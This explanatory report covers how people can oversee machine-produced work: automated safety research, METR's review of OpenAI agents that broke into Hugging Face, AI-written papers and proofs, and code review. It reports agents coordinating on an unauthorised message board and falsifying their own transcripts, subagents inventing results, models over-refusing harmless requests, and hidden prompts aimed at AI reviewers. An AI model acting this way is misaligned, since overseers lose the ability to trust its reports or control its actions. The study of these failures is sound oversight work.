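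The automatic checks also accepted methods that lowered the model's score for following instructions. To be accepted, a method had to avoid a statistically clear drop in the model's general abilities. All ten of the best methods passed, though all ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test was too small to reject a method unless the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but a drop in all ten is hard to dismiss. Someone who read only the verdicts would miss it. Chen and colleagues report the scores and state that the check rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller decline.

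Another check worked well because the researchers had anticipated that models might refuse harmless requests too often. In a week-long run on a larger model, the submission with the highest safety score reached 48 out of 100 but failed this check. The best submission to pass every check reached 22. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Without the check, the agents would have produced a less helpful model with a higher safety score. A side effect that the researchers had not anticipated could go undetected because there would be no check for it.

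### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Benchmarks do little to help reviewers find out what agents did and why. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long.

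Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough to read about a third of one percent of the text. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts. AI agents picked out most of these passages, but the investigators also read some at random.

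The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated each example's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, then wrote up their conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches.

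The investigators had good ways to detect errors in some of their results without reading everything. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they had an agent trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. On their second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts they had. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and when the investigators repeated the test, they traced 99 of 100 messages. They also had to estimate when each action happened. They tested their method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and predicting them, with a median error of 12 seconds.

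It was much harder to check whether a summary was fair. METR reports that people spot-checked as much as they could but found short passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. They discovered that one analysis agent had left out a large amount of data and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine.

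The first search for deception also missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. A new search then found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, but missed others that the investigators already knew about. The falsifications they saw were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Reviewers of ordinary code don't have this problem, because they can assume that the code they read is the code that will run.

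The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One attacking agent had given a malicious change a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident, making up about 5 percent of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

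METR believes competent people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. It also says the investigation would have been infeasible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right. The investigators learned far more than three people could have by reading, but they can't say with much confidence how much they missed.

### Time and access for outsiders

The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. After those two days, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and they had not yet discovered the falsified records. They returned twice because OpenAI invited them back.

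OpenAI gave the reviewers unredacted transcripts, access to its researchers and free computing that METR values at about $400,000. But OpenAI also controlled which data they received and could redact non-public information from their report. The reviewers couldn't run the main model involved, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

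OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate after a public incident, so we can't infer from this case how much access outsiders usually get before a release, though it suggests how much they would need. An evaluator with two days and a selection of transcripts could test for particular failures, but would have little chance of working out what a large group of agents had done.

### Guiding development without doing it

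In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people can guide automated AI development without carrying out its steps. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. Some of these services would help build better ones, while people decided what to develop and whether the results were acceptable. If he is right, human reviewers don't need to keep up with every experiment.

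Chen and colleagues' results support much of this. The agents carried out the research, and their best methods scored higher than one-shot proposals from 28 experienced researchers. In another 30 runs, the agents started from a human researcher's idea and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. People therefore contributed far more by choosing which kinds of misbehaviour to study, checking the benchmarks and deciding that a model which refuses harmless requests should fail than by suggesting how to solve the problem. This is close to the division of labour Drexler described.

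But the study deliberately used problems with good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of AI safety research are too vague to score and hard for people to supervise. Even without being dishonest, automated researchers could then produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could release an unsafe model believing it was safe. METR's investigation shows how such errors could go unnoticed, since the investigators could measure the accuracy of their timestamps to the second but had no comparable test for whether a summary was fair.

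The Hugging Face incident also casts doubt on the idea that each service will stick to its own task. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated, yet hundreds joined projects that no person had assigned. A few considered alerting a person, but none did. Someone who guides the work without doing it depends on being told when something goes wrong, or on a monitor that detects it. Drexler could fairly reply that this was a failure of isolation, and that better engineering could keep agents to their tasks. The incident doesn't refute his claim about what is possible, but it shows that giving agents limited tasks is not enough to make them behave like limited services.

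Slow feedback makes guidance harder too. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests were short. They warn that if some failures appear only when agents work for days, each test will take much longer and safety may improve more slowly than capability. A developer could then wait for the long tests, delaying the automated research, or rely on short tests that may miss the failures.

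## Reviewing machine-written papers and proofs

METR's investigators at OpenAI could at least read the records of what the agents had done. A referee, the expert who reviews a paper for a journal or conference, usually gets only the manuscript, sometimes with supporting files. Agents can now write a paper in days and a mathematical proof in hours, but most referees are volunteers who fit reviewing around their own research.

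### What a referee can check

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes a model more honest. A referee can judge from reading it whether the experiment could show this, whether the comparison was fair and whether the conclusions go beyond the results. She may also notice that two tables disagree or that the authors have ignored an important earlier paper. But she probably won't look up every reference, and she usually can't tell whether the authors ran the experiment as described or ran it twenty times and reported the best attempt. To check that, she would need the raw data, the code and a lot of computing time.

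Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on each manuscript, which is enough time to read a paper and think about it but not to repeat the work.

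Referees take a lot on trust. A detailed and fluent account of an experiment used to be some evidence that somebody had done it, because inventing the details was hard work. Language models can now invent them in seconds, so such an account is weaker evidence than it was.

### How many planted errors referees find

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) measured referees' detection rate by planting errors, much as Braz and colleagues did with code. They took three reports of medical trials already accepted by a journal and added nine major and five minor errors to each. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that the researchers asked 607 reviewers to take part and removed the original authors' names. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between about 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors,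 or roughly 30 percent.

Journals usually ask more than one referee to review a paper. If three referees each find 29 percent of the major errors and their misses are independent, together they find about 64 percent. The true figure is probably lower because some errors are hard for any referee to find.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials, such as a failure to explain how patients were assigned to treatments. Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. Checklists look more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research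 reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online checklist detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. However, checklists only help reviewers notice missing information, so they can't expose a fully described experiment that never took place.

These studies all come from medicine, and reviewers who know they are being studied may not review as they normally would. A detection rate of about 30 percent is still the best available starting point for thinking about machine-written papers.

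### Two committees, one set of papers

Referees also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of decisions, and that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

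The committees agreed on three-quarters of the decisions, yet half of the acceptances would have changed. These figures are consistent if the conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions. Out of 100 papers, each committee then accepts 25. If they disagree on 25 papers, each has accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected, which is half of its list. Two committees choosing 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38 on average, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

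Two competent reviewers can value the same result differently without either missing an error. But acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is sound, and it is even weaker if the author can try many times. A poor paper with a one-in-ten chance of acceptance will probably be rejected, but if an agent submits ten of them, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is accepted.

### AI on both sides of peer review

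Some machine-written papers have already passed review. Kirgis and colleagues describe three manuscripts written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 and submitted to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports that a leading language-research conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

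Conferences were struggling with peer review before machine-written papers arrived. Submissions have grown exponentially, according to Kirgis and colleagues, and organisers rely on software to match papers to reviewers. Many papers therefore go to people who are inexperienced or work in a different area. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code reviewers made less useful comments when they didn't know the files, and the same is probably true of referees who don't know a paper's subject.

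Some referees respond by getting an AI to write the review. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that authors have tried to take advantage of this by putting instructions to AI reviewers into their papers. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions a conference where hidden prompts caught AI-written reviews. A hidden prompt is text that software can extract from the file but a person doesn't notice, such as white letters on a white page. An organiser might use one to tell any chatbot reading the paper to include an odd phrase that a referee writing her own review would almost never use.

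Programs that guess from a text's style whether an AI wrote it are more likely than hidden phrases to lead to false accusations. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 reviews are AI-written, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. It flags 90 AI-written reviews and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged reviews are false positives. A hidden phrase avoids most of these errors, but it misses any referee who notices the phrase in the AI's review and deletes it. Neither method measures the quality of the review or the paper.

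There is some evidence that AI-written material gets through review. Using Retraction Watch's records, Sokolov found in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* that 23.6 percent of retractions in 2025 carried a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. This figure doesn't measure the share of papers that AI wrote, because journals retract only what somebody notices and reports. Retraction Watch also describes a publisher retracting an editorial by an education journal's own editors because it contained fake references. A program could catch many fake references by looking each one up in a database, so there is little reason to make a referee do it. Invented experiments are much harder to catch, because there is no database of experiments that were actually done.

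### Two papers that their referees knew well

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the weaknesses of ordinary peer review by finding much better referees. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. They then asked authors from the original papers to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use and separate credits for running experiments.

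The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one paper, the agent tested whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a fixed list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this might be circular, because a model that had merely picked up cheerful vocabulary would get a high score. He also thought the agent had hand-picked the traits, and wanted to see a comparison with models trained on ordinary instructions.

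The other question asked for an alarm that uses signals from inside a model to warn when its predictions from tables of data have become less accurate. The agent tried a few such signals, found that none worked well and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "proof by example". The paper recommended a different alarm instead, but Nguyen pointed out that the main text and appendix described different versions of it, and that both closely resembled methods other researchers had already published.

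The agents had been getting AI reviews of their drafts throughout, and the final ones raised many of the same objections.

| Human expert | AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| The personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| The word-counting measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
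| The alarm copies earlier methods | The alarm is off-the-shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |

The AI reviewers and the experts differed most in how much weight they gave each objection. The AI reviews listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An expert could see that some of these flaws were fatal. The AI reviewers that the agents set up mostly gave a "weak reject" to drafts that the experts considered much worse, and one outside tool recommended accepting early versions. Because both papers were poor, we can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

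The experts also knew things that weren't in the manuscripts. Nguyen had worked on similar signals and could confirm that they don't work. Africa could say what would have made the result useful to other researchers, which checking the agent's calculations would not have revealed.

Even these referees couldn't tell from a manuscript whether the experiments had happened. Kirgis and colleagues checked that separately by going through the agents' records and code. They found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments to make a paper look better. In five cases, a subagent (a helper that the main agent had started) invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught it each time. Without that instruction, some of these results might have reached a referee with nothing to distinguish them from real ones.

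The reviewers assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same problems, but newer models could do better. This method of review will also be hard to use widely, because it takes days and needs someone who has already spent months on the question.

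### 722 manuscripts at once

Mathematical proofs should be easier to review than experimental papers, because they don't depend on an experiment the reviewer can't see. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They covered 372 families of related results, including many claimed solutions to open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

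People read much more slowly. If a specialist could check each family of results in one working week, which seems optimistic, the whole release would take one person about eight years. Several hundred mathematicians could in principle do it in a few weeks, but most of them can't judge work outside their own area. As with the security code in the queueing example, the wait depends on the few people who understand each topic.

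Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found just going through the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

Poor writing made the work harder to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and couldn't follow it. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. However, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that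 the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

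Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had read the other 705 by then. Like a revert rate, the figure leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI published some of the results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If Lean's proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so a reader should check that none remain. Quartz (2026) notes that the ten Lean proofs OpenAI released in August contained none.

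As with the formal verification of software, people no longer have to read the proof, but they still have to read the statement. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. One way to write it is:

for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime.

If the author leaves out "greater than n", the statement is true for every n because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, but the conjecture would still be open.

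Anyone who knows the conjecture would notice this at once. Research-level statements are harder to check because they depend on layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

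Checking a theorem's statement can take far less work than understanding its proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use every day. The proof has 1,147 pages, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, and said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to read the whole Lean version, but the parts that define what the theorem means are presumably much shorter.

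Other mathematicians have to take the committee's word for some of this because OpenAI had not shared the written proof. OpenAI's advisory group on mathematics had recommended against giving selected people early access. The group warned of biased selection and borrowed reputation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. But the Lean version is now public, so anyone with the expertise can check whether the five physicists were right about the statement.

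### When the paper and the proof differ

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without establishing the argument in the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

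If so, the theorem still holds, but the written argument is unverified. A mathematician who spends a month studying the paper might be learning a method with a gap in it. People who only want to know whether the result is true can ignore the mismatch, but anyone hoping to reuse the ideas has to check them again. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved and that people still need to examine the proof.

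Even if the paper and the Lean proof match, nobody may understand why the theorem is true. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the release's proofs so far. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found much of the paper unclear and complained that it named earlier results without explaining them.

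A computer scientist who wants to know whether to keep looking for a better algorithm can rely on a theorem checked in Lean once she trusts the formal statement. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems, and the Lean version doesn't make those methods any clearer than the manuscript does.

Lean also can't show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found papers that already solved them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Every proof in those papers could have passed a Lean check. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, noticed the mistake and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know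 of a solution.

### Results without a certificate

All ten results in OpenAI's August release had Lean proofs. In the October release, only about 42 percent of the main results did, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had Lean proofs and the other 216 had to wait for people to read them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems.

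The warning is needed because of how OpenAI selected the results. If the model truly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for only 2 percent of the other 3,700, it produces 74 wrong proofs, and about a fifth of its apparent solutions are false. These rates are invented, and a good internal audit would remove many of the mistakes. But they show why the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has a point in asking OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, since outsiders can't otherwise tell how often it writes convincing but wrong proofs.

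In February, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to know whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong. The October model is much stronger, so its error rate should be lower, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

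The results without Lean proofs may also be less reliable. An attempt to formalise a proof fails wherever the argument has a real gap, so faulty proofs should be more common among those that nobody has managed to formalise. Other proofs may remain unformalised because nobody has tried yet, or because they use areas of mathematics for which Lean still lacks the basic definitions.

Asking another chatbot to referee machine-written papers and proofs is not much of a solution. The Information Age essay describes showing one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called the paper a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. The chatbot may be right, or it may have dismissed a correct proof because it couldn't follow it.

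Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody seems to have published how many of the results without Lean proofs have since been confirmed by specialists. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. He wasn't surprised that one mistake had spread to several papers. If the model had built 20 more papers on that construction before anyone noticed the wrong sign, all 20 would also have needed to be withdrawn or repaired.

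## Ways to ration human attention

People can't read everything that machines now produce, so someone has to decide what they will read. Developers disagree about how much of the code a person needs to see. They have several practical methods for reducing the amount of reading, and each method fails differently.

### Everything, nothing or the important parts

Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a group that publishes security advice, have guidelines requiring a person to review every change. Their reasons are security and the need for a human to take responsibility. A universal rule also means nobody has to guess in advance which changes are dangerous. Reading every change also keeps people familiar with the system. One software architect told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was his main way of understanding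 what was happening in the product, so he was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended.

A rule that requires approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code. If a team's agents write 10,000 lines a day, reading them at 300 lines an hour takes 33 hours, or almost seven hours a day for each of five people. Most teams would probably start approving changes they had only glanced at long before the workload got that high. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that code authors are already in such a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

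StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, went to the other extreme. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people must not write code and that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Agents work from specifications and scenarios, which describe how the software should behave in use, and keep revising the code until it passes. Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, compares these software factories to plants where robots work with the lights off, because only the machines that built a change check it.

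Banning human review could have the useful side effect of making a team write down what it knows about the product, much of which can stay in people's heads when they review the code themselves. For example, the team might write a scenario in which an ordinary user tries to export customer data and the program blocks the export. Agents can then check every later change against that scenario, but somebody has to think of it first.

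In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist in Stockholm, argues for replacing most human review with agents. He points out that a person usually sees only the changed lines, while an agent can consult the full file, its history and the tests, then fix a fault and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but people's time costs as much as before. He believes mandatory human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. He would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable, so his view is much less absolute than StrongDM's.

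Monperrus gives thin evidence for his claim that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps, citing Czerwonka and colleagues' 2015 abstract, which predates coding agents. His main answer to missed defects is to require several agents to agree before a merge, which helps less if they tend to miss the same defects. He acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. A comment telling the reviewer to ignore the next function might fool an agent but would make most people suspicious.

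It is also unclear who is responsible for code that nobody read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it. If an export feature leaks customer data, the company can name the person who wrote the scenarios, but that person never judged the code to be safe.

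As a compromise, people can review what a change is for, how it fits the design and anything that could do serious harm, while tests and agents check the rest. This makes good use of knowledge that agents lack. For example, a colleague who knows the rules about customer data can reject a bad plan in a minute, before an agent has written any code.

However, the code may not follow even a good plan. If an agent repairs the export button by removing its permission check, as in the earlier example, someone who reads only the plan will approve the change. Somebody also has to decide which changes are high-risk, usually before anyone has read them. Reviewers who stop reading the code may also gradually lose the context they need to judge designs. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that more changes were becoming a black box to him because he asked AI to translate them.

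### What developers say helps

Newman and colleagues have the best evidence so far on how reviewers are coping, although it comes from one large company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load. They then invited a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on code to take a survey, and analysed 2,590 responses, about 9 percent. Respondents answered different sets of questions, so many of the results rest on a few hundred people. The typical respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, two to three times the average at Google a decade earlier.

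Sixty-two percent said they found it difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of review, and 18 percent disagreed. Compared with before authors used AI, 56 percent found it harder to keep up and 22 percent found it easier. Sixty percent said they saw oversized changes more often, and 13 percent less often. Forty-seven percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 percent said this happened less often. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing.

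AI review had not solved the problem. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI review or saw its comments, and none was correlated with less difficulty keeping up. The 82 percent of respondents who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. Of the respondents who answered questions about its effects, 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent thought it had made them faster.

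AI review may still be useful despite this result, because developers with the most to review have the most reason to try it. Suppose busy developers would rate their difficulty at 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4 with it, while developers with little to review rate theirs at 3 and don't use AI. AI then helps everyone who uses it, but its users still report more difficulty than non-users. But the survey shows that AI review hasn't been enough on its own, since most people at the company use it and most still struggle to keep up.

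Respondents also chose the two strategies, apart from AI review tools, that had helped them most. The table shows nine of the 14 options.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | In their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
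| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before authors ask for review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Tools or processes decide which changes to review first | 17% | 8% |

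The two most popular strategies move work back to the author. Newman and colleagues asked separately about ways to use AI review, and the most popular was again to have authors run it before asking a person. Developers also wanted companies to put more resources into review and reward people for doing it. One interviewee mentioned pressure to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that managers measure speed but not how many rounds of review a change needs.

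The table is biased towards common strategies, because people can't easily recommend what they have never tried. Only 12 percent of respondents had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10 percent of all respondents put them in their top two. If people chose only from strategies they had experienced, most of those who had come across such sessions ranked them in their top two.

To manage their own attention, 57 percent of respondents had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, 34 percent spent more time reviewing, and 30 percent limited themselves to a smaller part of the codebase. These three methods were rated highest, but the ratings were too close to tell which helped most.

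Newman and colleagues warn that a strategy people call helpful may not be effective. A rule that shortens the queue will please reviewers whether or not it lets more defects through. Volunteer projects also can't adopt every strategy on the list, because they have no staff to reassign and little control over who sends them work.

### Limits on submissions

A team can protect its reviewers by limiting how many changes each author may have open at once. As the queueing model showed, such a limit keeps the queue stable only by turning work away, which can include good changes as easily as bad ones. Authors can also get around the limit by combining several changes into one or, on a public project, by opening another account.

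Another way to get fewer submissions is to stop rewarding them. A bug bounty pays people who report security flaws, and it works well as long as writing a convincing report takes skill. cURL ended its bounty because of AI-generated reports. If a bounty pays $500, a report that a chatbot wrote in a minute and that has a 1 percent chance of success is worth $5 on average to the sender, but a maintainer might need an hour to find out that it is wrong.

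Ending the payments removes that incentive, but it also discourages honest researchers who need the money. Suppose a hypothetical project receives 100 reports a month, of which five are genuine, and each takes an hour to check. The maintainers spend 20 hours per genuine report. If ending the bounty stops 80 of the false reports and two of the genuine ones, they spend only six hours per genuine report, but two flaws a month go unreported. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those flaws are and whether attackers find them. A real project could estimate its own numbers from old reports.

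### Smaller changes

Limiting the size of each change makes it easier to understand, and earlier sections described evidence that reviewers do worse on large ones. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the number of lines to review. A 600-line change takes two hours to read at 300 lines an hour, and so do six changes of 100 lines each. If a reviewer also needs five minutes to work out what each change is for, the split adds 25 minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if the reviewer finds more of the defects.

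Splitting can also hide a defect that appears only when two changes are combined. Suppose one change removes the permission check from the export button because a shared export function already checks permissions. Another rewrites that function without a check because the button already has one. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they let anyone export customer data. Fast-moving teams are particularly exposed. One interviewee's team had several interdependent changes in progress at once, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do.

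### Evidence from the author

Authors can save reviewers time by showing that a change works and explaining why they made it. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks his team to run their review agent before opening a pull request. He then asks AI the same review question about the finished pull request to check whether they did. He also wants a plan document kept with each change, explaining the design and the reasons for it.

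But agents can now produce this kind of evidence in seconds. In the survey, 47 percent said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before AI, and 20 percent said more often. However, 49 percent said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change when asked, and 26 percent said less often. Agents are probably writing good descriptions of code that the people submitting it don't understand, so a reviewer who treats a clear description as a sign of a careful author may be badly misled.

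Evidence is more useful if the reviewer can check it quickly. For a fix to a crash on empty tables, the author could supply a test that exports an empty table, fails on the old code and passes on the new. The reviewer can run the test in a few seconds and read it in about a minute. It doesn't matter much whether an agent wrote it, since the reviewer can see what the test does. But the reviewer can't tell from the test whether the author misunderstood the request.

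Some developers also want authors to disclose how they used AI. One said he would check every conditional in code written by a person, because people often get the logic wrong. Another developer would also ask whether a change was the right one to make if AI had written all of it. But several interviewees doubted the value of labels, partly because it is hard to say how much of a change AI wrote when an engineer and an agent worked on it together.

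### Sorting by risk

If a team has time to read only some of its changes, it should read the ones where reading prevents the most harm. Reading a change is worth the cost when

q·p·K > c,

where q is the probability that it still has a serious defect after the automatic checks, p is the probability that the reader finds the defect, K is the harm it would do and c is the cost of reading. If reading takes 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, c is $20. With a 2 percent chance of a serious defect and a 50 percent chance of finding it, a person should read the change if the defect would cost more than $2,000. A fault in the code that exports customer data could easily cost more than that, and a misaligned icon almost certainly wouldn't.

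Sorting changes by risk can help even if the sorting is quite inaccurate. Suppose reviewers have 400 hours for 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a serious fault. If they read everything, they have 2.4 minutes per change, and we assume they find 15 of the faults. If they read only the 2,000 changes ranked riskiest, they have 12 minutes per change, and we assume they find half the faults in them. They would then find more than 15 if those 2,000 included at least 31 of the 100 faulty changes. A random choice would include 20 on average, so the sorting only has to be somewhat better than chance.

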